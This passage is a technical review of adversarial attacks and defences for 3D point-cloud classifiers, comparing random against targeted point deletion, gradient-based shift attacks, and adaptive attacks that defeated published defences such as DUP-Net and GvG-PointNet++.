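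A much faster general method is unlikely to exist. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that finding the fewest yes-or-no features to flip to change a classification is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons such as M. The problem is easy for a single perceptron, because one can rank the features by importance and flip the top ones.

The proof uses the vertex-cover problem, which is to find the fewest vertices that touch every edge of a graph. The same idea works for deleting points. If each vertex is a point with its own pooled feature, and M errs only when every edge has lost at least one end, then the smallest removal that causes an error is the smallest vertex cover. So unless P = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm can find the minimum quickly for every network of PointNet's form. It may still be feasible to find for particular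 networks and inputs, and verifiers that exploit a network's structure can prove weaker statements about it.

Another option is to search over regions of the cloud instead of individual points. Xing and Lagniez divide each ModelNet40 cloud into 16 regions, which have only 65,536 subsets. Their method still assumes that a sufficient set stays sufficient when regions are added, and it guarantees the smallest set only if the search finishes within its budget. A removal search over regions would give the fewest regions whose loss changes the answer, but not the fewest points.

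### Time limits, and how others have used ISO

The published runs were far from exhaustive. Wicker and Kwiatkowska gave ISO 2 seconds per object on ModelNet10 and 5 seconds on ModelNet40. They call ISO a verification approach, meaning one that guarantees a minimal adversarial example or proves that none exists. In their conclusion, they use the same label for a run of 4 seconds per input. At the assumed 10,000 tests per second, 4 seconds would cover about 2% of the pairs of points in a 2,048-point cloud.

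Their measured removals are therefore upper bounds on robustness, and would be even if Theorem 2 were true. This doesn't weaken their case against random removal, because any smaller removal that ISO missed would mean that random removal overestimates robustness by even more.

The Oxford University repository's entry for Wicker and Kwiatkowska's paper lists no correction. Other researchers have used ISO as an attack without relying on the theorems. *PointGuard* (2021), which introduces a defence based on voting over random parts of a cloud, uses ISO to measure how well undefended networks withstand deletions. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) adapts it to classifiers that combine votes on several versions of a cloud. The adapted attack runs ISO on each version and counts how often ISO marks each point as critical. It then deletes a fixed number of points, choosing those with the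 highest counts, instead of searching for the smallest removal.

Both groups concluded that the attack was too weak. In the PointGuard experiments, an undefended network attacked by ISO sometimes had higher accuracy than the defence could guarantee. But the two figures describe different classifiers. The accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the undefended network's robust accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy is a lower bound on the defended network's. The undefended network may just tolerate deletions well.

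Zhang and colleagues noted that accuracy was much higher under deletion than when an attacker added or modified the same number of points. Even a perfect deletion attack might reduce accuracy less, because an added point can push a pooled maximum to a value that no point in the object produces, whereas a deletion can only lower it to the next-largest value already present.

A more direct test would use clouds of about 20 points. These have only about a million subsets each, so a tester could find the true minimum and compare it with ISO's result.

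## How far random removal overstated robustness

Wicker and Kwiatkowska trained a PointNet on ModelNet40 that classified 79.4% of test objects correctly after a quarter of each object's points were removed at random. When ISO chose the same number of points to remove, accuracy was 17.9%.

They trained six networks, a VoxNet and a PointNet for each of three datasets, and tested each network on 200 objects. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

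| Network | Data | Nothing removed | Random, 25% | ISO, 25% | Gap | Random, 50% | ISO, 50% | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxNet | ModelNet10 | 79.8 | 72.1 | 1.0 | 71.1 | 66.9 | 0 | 66.9 |
| VoxNet | ModelNet40 | 76.1 | 60.9 | 0 | 60.9 | 39.1 | 0 | 39.1 |
| VoxNet | KITTI | 71.5 | 55.5 | 0 | 55.5 | 30.0 | 0 | 30.0 |
| PointNet | ModelNet10 | 86.1 | 84.0 | 27.0 | 57.0 | 83.0 | 5.0 | 78.0 |
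| PointNet | ModelNet40 | 82.5 | 79.4 | 17.9 | 61.5 | 78.2 | 4.1 | 74.1 |
| PointNet | KITTI | 73.0 | 72.5 | 49.5 | 23.0 | 72.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 |

Wicker and Kwiatkowska conclude that random removal generally overestimates robustness "by around 60%". That is a fair summary for the four ModelNet networks, where the gap averages 63 percentage points with a quarter of the input removed and 65 with half removed. The corresponding averages are 39 and 32 for the two KITTI networks, and 55 and 54 for all six networks.

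These gaps are differences in accuracy, whereas pointwise robustness is the size of a change, so we can compare how much of the input each method had to delete to lower accuracy by the same amount. In five of the six networks, ISO lowered accuracy more by deleting 25% of the input than random deletion did by deleting 95%. PointNet on ModelNet40, for example, was still 35.9% accurate after losing 95% of the points at random. At that accuracy, the random test overstated the necessary deletion by a factor of at least 3.8. For PointNet on KITTI, the factor was between 1.9 and 3.8.

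This random test was stricter than the earlier one by Qi and colleagues. It stopped at an object's first error, so an object misclassified after 100 deletions counted as an error at every larger budget, even if later deletions would have corrected the answer. Qi and colleagues measured accuracy separately at each budget. The stricter count can only lower the figures for random removal, yet they were still close to the earlier ones.

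PointNet held up much better on KITTI than on the CAD models, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska do not explain why. The task has only three classes, so there are fewer wrong labels PointNet could give a damaged object. ISO may also have searched less well on scanned objects. The objects alone cannot explain the difference, since VoxNet's accuracy on the same data fell to zero.

### Headline figures that the table does not support

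According to the paper's abstract, these networks drop to 0% accuracy in the worst case after losing at most 6.5% of the occupied input. That figure holds only for VoxNet on ModelNet40. VoxNet on ModelNet10 still had 1.0% accuracy with 25% removed, and on all three datasets PointNet reached 0% only when somewhere between 50% and 75% was removed.

Once ISO could delete half of the data, five models fell below 10% accuracy, but PointNet on KITTI kept 37.5%. Wicker and Kwiatkowska incorrectly write that every model fell below 10%.

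According to the conclusion, a black-box search produced the 6.5% result using only 4 seconds per input. That time is plausible for VoxNet, where the black-box search averaged 1.44 seconds on KITTI, but not for PointNet, where it took about 24 seconds. With white-box access, the better estimate took little extra time on PointNet, about 5 seconds per object compared with 3.54 for the random test.

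With 200 test objects, every accuracy should be a multiple of 0.5%. All the KITTI accuracies are, but most of the ModelNet ones are not (17.9% of 200 is 35.8 objects). The ModelNet figures may be averages over classes or over several runs, or the number of objects may have differed. In any case, an error of a few percentage points, which a sample of 200 would produce anyway, cannot account for gaps of 23 to 78 points.

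### Choosing points by their saliency

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method. They define a point's contribution as how much deleting it increases the network's loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct class. Measuring the contribution of every combination of points is infeasible, and a point is either deleted or kept, so deletion has no gradient that could indicate which points are best to delete.

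They therefore replace deletion with a movement that does have a gradient, sliding a point towards the centre of the cloud. The centre is the median of the points' coordinates along each axis. The idea is that a point on the surface carries information about the shape, and a point at the centre carries almost none. Each point gets a saliency score

sᵢ = −(∂L/∂rᵢ) · rᵢ^(1+α)

where L is the loss, rᵢ is the point's distance from the centre, and α is a constant that they set to 1. If pulling the point inwards raises the loss, the derivative is negative and the score is positive. With α = 0, the score would be slope times distance, the usual straight-line estimate of how much the loss rises when the point travels all the way to the centre. Setting α to 1 gives extra weight to outlying points. Two points with the same slope of −0.5, at distances of 0.4 and 0.8, score 0.08 and 0.32.

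One backward pass through the network yields the scores of all points. The algorithm deletes a few of the highest-scoring points, recalculates the scores for the rest, and repeats until it has used up its budget. (The published pseudocode swaps the highest and lowest scores, but the text makes the intention clear.)

To check the approximation, Zheng and colleagues made thousands of pairs of clouds, deleting 100 of the 1,024 points from one cloud in each pair and moving the same 100 to the centre in the other. PointNet classified both clouds the same way in more than 95% of pairs. However, the centre is not as neutral as they assume. In *InfoCons*, a paper on explaining point-cloud networks, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collapsed an entire cloud into one position, and PointNet classified it as a guitar with 99.2% certainty. They also found that the saliency score tends to select clusters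 of points at an object's corners, and much the same ones for every network.

As with ISO, such flaws can only weaken the search, because the final test really deletes the points.

In *No-Box Attacks on 3D Point Cloud Classification*, Naderi, Dinesh and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with random deletion and added a fourth network, PointConv, which applies learned convolutions directly to points. Their attack success rates include objects misclassified from the start, since PointConv's success rate of 22.01% after 100 deletions and its accuracy of 77.99% add up to 100%. The table below therefore converts their success rates to accuracies by subtracting them from 100%. In every row, the attack deleted 200 of 1,024 points from each ModelNet40 object.

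| Network | Source | Random (%) | Saliency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | Zheng and colleagues | 87.7 | 44.3 |
| PointNet | Naderi and colleagues | 85.9 | 33.0 |
| PointNet++ | Zheng and colleagues | 88–90 | 58.5 |
| PointNet++ | Naderi and colleagues | 88.6 | 61.8 |
| DGCNN | Zheng and colleagues | 89–91 | 64.2 |
| DGCNN | Naderi and colleagues | 88.7 | 56.5 |
| PointConv | Naderi and colleagues | 88.1 | 64.1 |

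Random removal overstated robustness by 24 to 53 points in every case, with a removal budget of about 20% of the cloud. PointNet did worst in both studies. The order of the next two networks is less certain, since DGCNN did better than PointNet++ in the first study and worse in the second.

Saliency maps also did more damage than Zheng and colleagues' deletion of critical points, which left PointNet at 58.1%. That baseline is a different algorithm from ISO, so the result does not show that saliency maps beat ISO. The baseline ignores whether a point supports the correct class, never checks the network's confidence, removes the same number of points from every object, and restores none of them. ISO's 17.9% on ModelNet40 is not directly comparable with the saliency result either, because the trained networks, cloud densities and budgets all differed.

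### Newer networks and stronger searches

Later architectures also lose accuracy, though the amount varies a good deal. *3D-ANC* tests the saliency attack on three undefended networks, deleting 200 of 2,048 points in 20 rounds. This is about 10% of each cloud, half the share deleted in the earlier tests. The newest of the three networks, Point Cloud Transformer (PCT), uses attention, which lets the features of each point depend on those of all the others. ShapeNet is another collection of CAD models.

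| Network | ModelNet40, before | After | ShapeNet, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 86.2% | 65.0% | 78.6% | 57.4% |
| DGCNN | 88.9% | 69.6% | 80.5% | 68.3% |
| PCT | 89.6% | 82.9% | 77.5% | 66.1% |

On ModelNet40 the transformer looks far more robust than the others, with a loss of under 7 percentage points. On ShapeNet it lost about 11, nearly as many as DGCNN, though the ShapeNet losses are approximate because the attacks ran on a subset of the test objects. The ModelNet40 result alone is weak evidence that attention protects a network from missing points.

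In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that had learned to match point clouds with images and text. Deleting 200 points lowered its accuracy on ModelNet40 from 71.0% to 53.0%. With their proposed defence, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 78.3%. On ScanObjectNN, a set of real scans with background clutter, the undefended model seemed to lose little accuracy, falling from 52.7% to 49.0%. But when they used points chosen by attacking a different network, its accuracy fell to 47.9%. By the rule of Carlini and colleagues, this means that the white-box attack needs fixing and the 49.0% figure is too high.

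A comparison by Li and colleagues shows most clearly how much the choice of search matters. They deleted 500 of the 1,024 points in each ModelNet40 object and measured DGCNN's accuracy, changing only the method used to rank the points.

| Method | How it ranks points | Accuracy | Seconds per cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map, one pass | Gradient towards the centre | 89.9% | 0.05 |
| Saliency map, 20 rounds | The same, recalculated | 79.9% | 0.85 |
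| CP++ | Average size of each point's features | 75.1% | 0.01 |
| InfoCons, 20 rounds | A small network trained to select informative points | 63.7% | 0.29 |
| LIME3D, 100 queries | A simple model fitted to the outputs for thinned copies | 68.0% | 0.54 |
| LIME3D, 1,000 queries | The same, with more copies | 45.2% | 4.54 |

A tester who used only the one-pass saliency map would have reported that DGCNN loses little accuracy when half its points are removed. The most damaging method worked without access to the weights but needed more queries. Results also depend on how the saliency attack is implemented. Zheng and colleagues reduced DGCNN's accuracy to 64.2% with only 200 deletions, while Li and colleagues measured 79.9% after 500. The transformer's high accuracy under a saliency attack may therefore be partly due to a weak attack, and a query-based search on the same network would be a useful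 check.

### Average case and worst case

One objection to all of these comparisons is that random and targeted removal measure different things. With a quarter of the points missing, PointNet's 79.4% under random removal is a reasonable forecast for independent sensor dropout, while its 17.9% under targeted removal is far too low.

Random-removal results can be called overestimates only if someone reads them as the worst case, which is what pointwise robustness measures, or uses them as the only evidence for a general claim that a network is robust to missing data.

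Results for random removal can also differ between two networks of the same design. *INTACT* (2025), a paper on training networks for noisy laser scans, reports that dropping 50% of the points, apparently at random, reduced PointNet's accuracy on ModelNet40 from 90.4% to 58.8% and PointNet++'s from 92.5% to 86.4%. In Wicker and Kwiatkowska's experiment, dropping the same share reduced PointNet's accuracy by only 4 percentage points. Training or data preparation must account for much of the difference. To measure an overestimate, a tester therefore has to run both kinds of removal on the same trained network, as Wicker and Kwiatkowska did, instead of taking the figure for random removal from another paper.

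Some point losses follow the shape of the object, as when an obstruction hides one part of it. These fall between a deliberate attack and independent sensor noise, and Naderi and colleagues provide some evidence that they could be harmful. They computed 14 geometric features for every point, including its distance from the centre of the object and from the average position of its neighbours. Using three networks, they fitted a linear formula that predicts saliency scores from these features, and deleted the 200 points with the highest predicted scores. The attack never ran the target network, but accuracy still fell to 61.9% for PointNet, 74.3% for PointNet++ and 64.9% for DGCNN. It fell to 69.9% for PointConv, which was not used to fit the formula. With random deletion, accuracy was between 86% and 89% for all four networks.

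So an attacker doesn't need a network's gradients to find points whose removal is harmful. Many of these points lie on recognisable parts, such as chair legs, wing tips and the corners of a seat, and an obstruction could hide a whole part at once. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen on a road, and no real obstruction would remove exactly the 200 highest-scoring points.

### Whether the object keeps its label

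These tests all measure accuracy against the original label, which is reasonable only if the thinned cloud still looks like the original object. Zheng and colleagues admit that it sometimes doesn't. They say that their first example, a bench that lost 5% of its points, could fool a person as well as the network, as could several other clouds in the paper. A lamp without its base may no longer be recognisable as a lamp, so a network that labels it as something else has not obviously made a mistake.

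The gap between targeted and random deletion becomes harder to interpret as more points are removed. When Zheng and colleagues deleted 600 of 1,024 points by saliency, PointNet's accuracy fell to nearly zero, compared with over 80% for random deletion. But the attack had removed 59% of the cloud, starting with the most distinctive parts, and a person might not have done much better. Random deletion of the same number of points leaves a sparse but even covering of the whole shape, so part of the gap may reflect a difference in how recognisable the remaining points are. Li and colleagues likewise warn that a large loss of accuracy may come from pushing a cloud outside the range of realistic objects. The same caution applies to ISO's results with half of the points removed.

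Small removals are the best answer to this objection. The man in the winter coat was classified as a plant after losing 32 of 2,048 points, or 1.6%, and Wicker and Kwiatkowska also show a car that PointNet classified as a sofa after 26 points had changed. VoxNet's collapse on ModelNet40 required removing 6.5% of the occupied input. Even a small removal does not guarantee that the object stays recognizable, as the bench shows. The direct test would be to ask people to label the thinned clouds, which neither group reports doing.

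Other networks can serve as a rough substitute for human judges. If deleting points had destroyed the shape, a second network should also fail on the same clouds. Naderi and colleagues attacked PointNet to choose which 100 of 1,024 points to delete, then gave the thinned clouds to the other three networks.

| Network | Error, 100 random deletions | Error, 100 deletions chosen against PointNet |
|---|---|---|
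| PointNet | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| PointNet++ | 11.7% | 17.9% |
| DGCNN | 10.2% | 17.0% |
| PointConv | 11.0% | 15.6% |

At a budget of 10%, PointNet's error rate rose by 26 percentage points and the other networks' by only 5 to 7. Most of the objects that PointNet newly got wrong must therefore have kept enough of their shape for another network to recognise them. Objects becoming unrecognisable explains at most a modest part of the rise in PointNet's errors. These results don't show whether the same is true at 25% or 50%.

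The striking single examples are not typical, though. In *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, Zhang and colleagues measured how PointNet's accuracy falls when a small number of points are deleted from clouds of 1,024. Their search scores each point by the gaps between the largest and next-largest feature values, deletes the most important point, recalculates the scores, and repeats.

| Points deleted | Share of cloud | Accuracy |
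|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 89.2% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 83.9% |
| 40 | 3.9% | 78.9% |
| 100 | 9.8% | 69.3% |
| 200 | 19.5% | 67.6% |

Removing 2% of the points caused a net loss of about 6% of the objects that PointNet had classified correctly, and removing 3.9% caused a net loss of about 12%. These shares are probably too low, because this search was far from the best available. At 200 deletions, it reduced PointNet's accuracy to 67.6%, while saliency maps reduced it to 44.3% in one study and 33.0% in another.

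## Moved, added and rotated points, and defences that failed under stronger attacks

Shifts are easier to optimise than deletions, because a point can move by any amount and the network's gradient gives the direction that raises the loss fastest. Testers can therefore use two search methods already standard for images. Early upper bounds from these searches were often far too high, partly because the searches were inefficient and partly because testers did not adapt them to the defences under test.

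### Two ways to search for harmful shifts

Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a fixed perturbation budget and looks for the most damaging change within it. If Xₜ is the altered cloud after t steps, the next step is

Xₜ₊₁ = Π( Xₜ + α · sign(∇L(Xₜ)) )

where L is the loss, α is the step size, and Π returns any coordinate that has left the budget to its edge. Suppose a coordinate starts at 0.300, the budget is 0.05 and the step size is 0.005. If a higher value increases the loss, the attack moves the coordinate to 0.305, then 0.310, and reaches 0.350 after ten steps. Π then holds it there unless the gradient changes sign. All 3,072 coordinates of a 1,024-point cloud move at once in this way. Because the budget applies to each coordinate separately, a whole point can travel up to √3 × 0.05, or about 0.087.

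*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) mostly uses 200 such steps. Its coordinates run from −1 to 1, so a budget of 0.05 is 2.5% of that range. For each object, PGD shows only whether the attack succeeds at one budget, so testers report its results as adversarial accuracy.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that works. Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, adapted it to point clouds. They choose a wrong class t as the target and

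minimise max( 0, maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′) ) + λ · D(x, x′)

where Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i and D is a distance. If a bottle scores 5 for "bottle" and 2 for "chair", and the target is "chair", the first term is 3. It falls to zero once "chair" has caught up. From then on only the distance counts, so the search pulls the points back towards their original positions. If λ is too large the attack fails, and if it is too small the points move further than they need to. Xiang and colleagues therefore ran a ten-step binary search over λ and kept the smallest successful change. They aimed 250 ModelNet40 objects at nine wrong classes each, and PointNet gave the chosen wrong answer in all 2,250 cases.

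Each successful run gives an upper bound on the network's robustness for that object. A bound from a single target class may be higher than necessary, because a change to any other class counts too. The smallest distance over all nine targets would be a better estimate.

### How much a better search lowers the estimate

Even when an attack succeeds on every object, its distances can be far above the minimum. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the attack by Xiang and colleagues with a new one, SubAttack. SubAttack moves each point in proportion to the size of its gradient and adjusts its step length according to how quickly the loss is changing. It also divides the cloud at random into four parts. Before each step, it tries all 15 combinations of these parts and moves only the combination with the best trade-off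 between damage and distortion.

The table gives the average total shift (ℓ₂) that each attack needed. CurveNet is a network that groups points along curves. The older attack succeeded on every object and SubAttack on at least 99.5%.

| Network | ModelNet40, older attack | ModelNet40, SubAttack | ScanObjectNN, older attack | ScanObjectNN, SubAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.768 | 0.163 | 0.735 | 0.215 |
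| DGCNN | 1.388 | 0.296 | 1.127 | 0.137 |
| PCT | 1.366 | 0.275 | 1.244 | 0.212 |
| CurveNet | 1.278 | 0.261 | 1.536 | 0.286 |

For PointNet on ModelNet40, the older estimate was at least 4.7 times too high. SubAttack took about one second per object and the older attack took 94, so a lack of computing power does not explain the overestimate. A total shift of 0.163 over 1,024 points corresponds to a typical movement of 0.005 per point, in a cube with sides of 1. Relative to the object's size, that is about the same as the KITTI scanner's distance error on a four-metre car, although sensor errors do not follow the gradient.

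A weak search can also rank the robustness of networks in the wrong order. On the real scans in ScanObjectNN, PointNet looks the easiest of the four networks to fool with the older attack, but DGCNN is the easiest with SubAttack.

### Adding points, moving the fewest, and turning the object

Point addition tests how many spurious points it takes to change the network's answer and how close to the object they can lie. Because there are too many possible positions to search blindly, Xiang and colleagues start with copies of critical points, which leave PointNet's pooled maxima unchanged. They then move the copies with the Carlini-Wagner method and count those that end up more than 0.01 from the original cloud. Every targeted attack succeeded. For objects of 1,024 points, the attacks added an average of 51 points when minimising Chamfer distance and 88 when minimising Hausdorff distance.

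Kim, Hua and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning on 3D Point Clouds*, look for the fewest points that have to move to fool a network. They give each point an on/off switch and include the number of switches turned on in the quantity they minimise. Exact minimisation is NP-hard, so they let the switches take any value between 0 and 1 during the search. On ModelNet40, the attack fooled PointNet on 89.4% of objects and moved 36 points on average, or 3.5% of the cloud. It found no upper bound on the number of points needed for the remaining 10.6%.

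About half of the points that the attack moved were critical, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign that it finds the critical set. But Dovrat and colleagues counted 429 critical points in an average cloud of 1,024, so the overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, since about 42% of randomly chosen points would also be critical.

Rotating an object tests whether the network's prediction depends on the object's orientation. In *On Isometry Robustness of Deep 3D Point Cloud Models under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues divide the range of possible angles into blocks, try random rotations, and sample more often from the blocks where earlier attempts succeeded. They fooled PointNet on 69.5% of the ModelNet40 objects with rotations of up to 11.25° about each axis and at most 100 attempts per object.

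Rotations of up to 2.81° alone succeeded only 5.5% of the time. The 95% success rate that *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* cites for this range is for a second attack, which also distorts the shape. When that attack needed a distortion, it changed the squared length of some line through the object by 36% on average, which means stretching the object by about 16% in one direction or shrinking it by about 20%. The 95% figure therefore greatly understates PointNet's robustness to very small rotations.

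### Why 3D networks first looked easy to defend

In *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, Liu, Yu and Su (2019) concluded that point-cloud networks were "more easily defensible" than image classifiers. Their best defence, outlier removal, measures each point's average distance to its ten nearest neighbours and deletes the points whose average is more than one standard deviation above the cloud's mean. A second defence deletes the 100 points with the largest gradients. A third, adversarial training, adds attacked objects to the training data.

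They used 16 easily distinguished ModelNet40 classes and attacked only objects that PointNet had classified correctly. The table gives the resulting error rates in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outlier removal | Large-gradient removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| One step, total shift limited | 39.8 | 7.3 | 4.6 | 10.2 |
| Ten steps, total shift limited | 74.2 | 37.1 | 16.2 | 19.9 |
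| Ten steps, all points moved equally far | 64.5 | 59.1 | 19.7 | 32.2 |

Outlier removal cut the error rate under the ten-step attack from 74.2% to 16.2%. But this attack maximises PointNet's loss, computed without the removal step. Because only the total shift is limited, the attack can push a few influential points a long way out, and outlier removal then deletes those points.

The results in the last row already suggested a weakness in the defences. That attack moves all points equally far, which creates fewer outliers. It was weaker than the other ten-step attack against the undefended network, but it did more damage to every defended one. The defences therefore worked better against one pattern of shifts than another. The natural next test would have been an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence.

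### How DUP-Net and GvG-PointNet++ hid the gradient

Sun and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on two later defences. The first, DUP-Net, removes outliers from the point cloud and then uses the network PU-Net to add points before PointNet classifies the result.

The removal step hides the gradient. It either keeps a point or deletes it, so a tiny movement almost never changes the decision, and the gradient gives no information about how to keep a point from being deleted. Sun and colleagues solved this by treating the decision as fixed for one step at a time. They run the removal step, note which points survive, and compute the gradient for those points through PU-Net and PointNet. After moving the points, they run the removal step again. The resulting gradient is approximate but good enough to guide the search.

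The table gives accuracies in per cent under Carlini-Wagner attacks on different parts of the system.

| Attack computed on | PointNet alone | PU-Net and PointNet | Full DUP-Net | Average total shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.3 | 87.5 | 86.3 | 0 |
| PointNet | 0.0 | 23.9 | 84.5 | 0.77 |
| PU-Net and PointNet | 2.3 | 0.0 | 74.7 | 0.71 |
| Full DUP-Net | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.62 |

The 84.5% in the second row comes from the kind of attack used in DUP-Net's original evaluation. An attack on the full system reduced it to zero.

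The adapted attack needed about twice the distance, 1.62 instead of 0.77, which suggests that DUP-Net made PointNet somewhat harder to fool. The distance matters because an attack with no limit on it can eventually defeat any classifier. However, Sun and colleagues also ran PGD with small fixed budgets. When each coordinate could move by at most 0.01, DUP-Net's accuracy was 5.4%, slightly below the 7.1% for PointNet without the defence. Even if every coordinate in a cloud of 2,048 points moved by the full 0.01, the total shift would be only 0.78, so for most objects, less than half of 1.62 was enough to cause some error. The Carlini-Wagner attack probably needed more distance than PGD partly because it had to reach one particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error.

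The second defence, GvG-PointNet++, computes features for 128 local regions of the object. The network also predicts the centre of the whole object from each region's features. If a prediction is too far from the true centre, the network treats the region as tampered with and discards its features.

A discarded region has no influence on the class scores, so the classification loss has no gradient there and gives ordinary PGD no direction in which to move the region's points. Sun and colleagues designed two attacks whose objectives include the error of the centre predictions. The first raises the classification loss while keeping the centre predictions accurate, so that the altered regions pass the check. The second ignores the class and makes the centre predictions as inaccurate as possible. The network then discards so many regions that it can no longer recognise the object.

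| What PGD optimises | Budget 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 30.6% | 21.4% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| High classification loss, accurate centres | 20.1% | 12.6% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Inaccurate centres only | 17.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Sun and colleagues report success rates of 100% for their adaptive attacks. Against GvG-PointNet++, the attacks reached that rate only at the larger budgets, and 17.9% of the objects withstood the attack at a budget of 0.01. The adaptive attacks also improved on the ordinary attack by less against GvG-PointNet++ than against DUP-Net.

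The original evaluation of GvG-PointNet++ limited the total shift instead of the shift in each coordinate. The largest budget that Sun and colleagues tried for this kind of attack let a typical coordinate move by 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1. A change that large can destroy the shape, yet accuracy under ordinary PGD was still 15.4%, which is a reason to suspect the attack before crediting the defence. The two adaptive attacks reduced accuracy to 2.1% and 2.7%.

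### One network, seven scores

The choice of attack matters just as much for a network without a filter. Sun and colleagues trained a PointNet on attacked objects and tested it with seven attacks, all with a budget of 0.05 per coordinate. They did the same with two variants that replace max pooling with the median or the sum of the features in each dimension. The table gives the three networks' adversarial accuracies in per cent.

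| Attack | Access | Max | Median | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, a single gradient step | White-box | 72.8 | 77.6 | 44.4 |
| SPSA, gradient estimated from 2,000 queries | Black-box | 69.2 | 71.1 | 65.3 |
| NES, gradient estimated from 2,000 queries | Black-box | 67.1 | 65.2 | 62.3 |
| Evolutionary search | Black-box | 53.4 | 57.8 | 52.7 |
| BIM, 200 very small steps | White-box | 24.3 | 23.3 | 33.5 |
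| MIM, 200 small steps with momentum | White-box | 23.5 | 14.5 | 37.5 |
| PGD, 200 larger steps from a random start | White-box | 16.1 | 7.5 | 25.1 |

The standard PointNet, with max pooling, is 72.8% accurate under the single-step attack, 69.2% under a query-based one and 16.1% under PGD, all with the same budget. Only the lowest figure is of much use as an estimate of worst-case accuracy. BIM and PGD both take 200 steps and differ mainly in step size and starting point, yet their results for this network are eight percentage points apart.

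By the rule of Carlini and colleagues, FGSM is too weak an attack, since it does less damage than the black-box searches.

The ranking of the three variants also reverses, with median pooling moving from first under FGSM to last under PGD and sum pooling from last to first. Sun and colleagues found that attacks need many more steps to raise the loss of a network with median pooling. In a related experiment with longer adversarial training, the accuracy of the median-pooling network was still falling after 1,000 attack steps, whereas the other variants had usually levelled off by 200. The 7.5% for median pooling is therefore probably still too high.

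### Adversarial training and sorting-based pooling

Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of max L(x + e, y, θ), with the maximum over all shifts e within the budget

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. For each batch of training objects, the attack finds harmful shifts, and the network then trains on the shifted clouds. Training time grows in proportion to the number of attack steps, so Sun and colleagues used seven in most of their experiments.

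They argue that max pooling limits what a network can learn this way. In the five-point example, the first feature has values 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. Max pooling passes on only the 0.9, so one point contributes to the weight update in that dimension, and in a cloud of 1,024 points the other 1,023 contribute nothing.

Sorting-based pooling sorts the values in each dimension from largest to smallest and feeds the whole list into a learned function. The order of the points still makes no difference, but every point can contribute. If the function is a weighted sum with weights of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, for example, the pooled value is 0.70. If an attacker lowers the largest feature from 0.9 to 0.5, the maximum falls by 0.40 but the weighted sum falls by only 0.24.

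DeepSym, Sun and colleagues' version, feeds the sorted list into a small five-layer network. After seven-step training, a PointNet with DeepSym had an adversarial accuracy of 33.6%, compared with 16.1% for max pooling. Two existing sorting methods reached about 30%, and attention-based methods reached 22% to 25%. Accuracy on unaltered objects was 82.7% with DeepSym and 80.5% with max pooling.

With 20-step training, DeepSym reached 47.0% and max pooling about 18.5%. This was a large improvement for its time, but the network still misclassified more than half of the objects when coordinates could move by 2.5% of the full width. The 47.0% is also only an upper bound, because it was measured with 200-step PGD.

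### Recent benchmarks and purifiers

Comparisons of defences have become larger since then, but not always stricter. *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested defences with 11 attacks on eight networks. Average accuracy under attack was 67.06% without a defence. Outlier removal raised it to 75.19%, and IF-Defense, which reconstructs the object's surface, raised it to 78.4%. Combining outlier removal, surface reconstruction and "hybrid training" on clouds with added, removed and shifted points gave the best result, 83.45%.

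In this benchmark, the attacker knows neither the defence nor the weights of the network. Ji and colleagues compute every attack on a separate PointNet and then apply the altered clouds to the network under test. They consider this more realistic because manufacturers rarely publish the models in their products. The averages are useful for predicting how a network would fare against an attacker with so little knowledge, but they are far too high as estimates of pointwise robustness, which does not depend on what an attacker knows.

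The attack by Xiang and colleagues succeeds every time when aimed directly at an undefended PointNet, but in the benchmark it lowered an undefended PointNet's accuracy only from 87.6% to 85.6%. The attack stops at the smallest shift that fools one network, which is often too small to fool another. Xiang and colleagues had already found that only 5.5% of their shifted clouds fooled a second PointNet with different initial weights.

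IF-Defense averaged 78.4% accuracy, but a PGD attack reduced PointConv with this defence to 28.6%. The published average of 79.35% for hybrid training on its own needs checking. For four of the eight networks, several of the accuracies match those of IF-Defense to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

Purification defences try to undo an attack before the point cloud reaches the network. *PWAVEP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranks points by how strongly they affect the network's loss and how isolated they are, then deletes the top 1% and smooths the next 9%. Under five recent attacks on ModelNet40, four networks scored between 66% and 90% with this purifier and at most 8% without it.

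These attacks target the classifier, and the purifier then cleans the result. The threat model gives the attacker full access to the classifier and the dataset but does not mention the purifier. The 66–90% range is therefore comparable to DUP-Net's 84.5%, not to DUP-Net's accuracy under an adaptive attack. Plain outlier removal scored 59–85% in the same tests, although Sun and colleagues had shown years earlier how to bypass such a filter. Because a defence with a known bypass scores this well, the tests cannot show whether a newer purifier would survive an adaptive attack.

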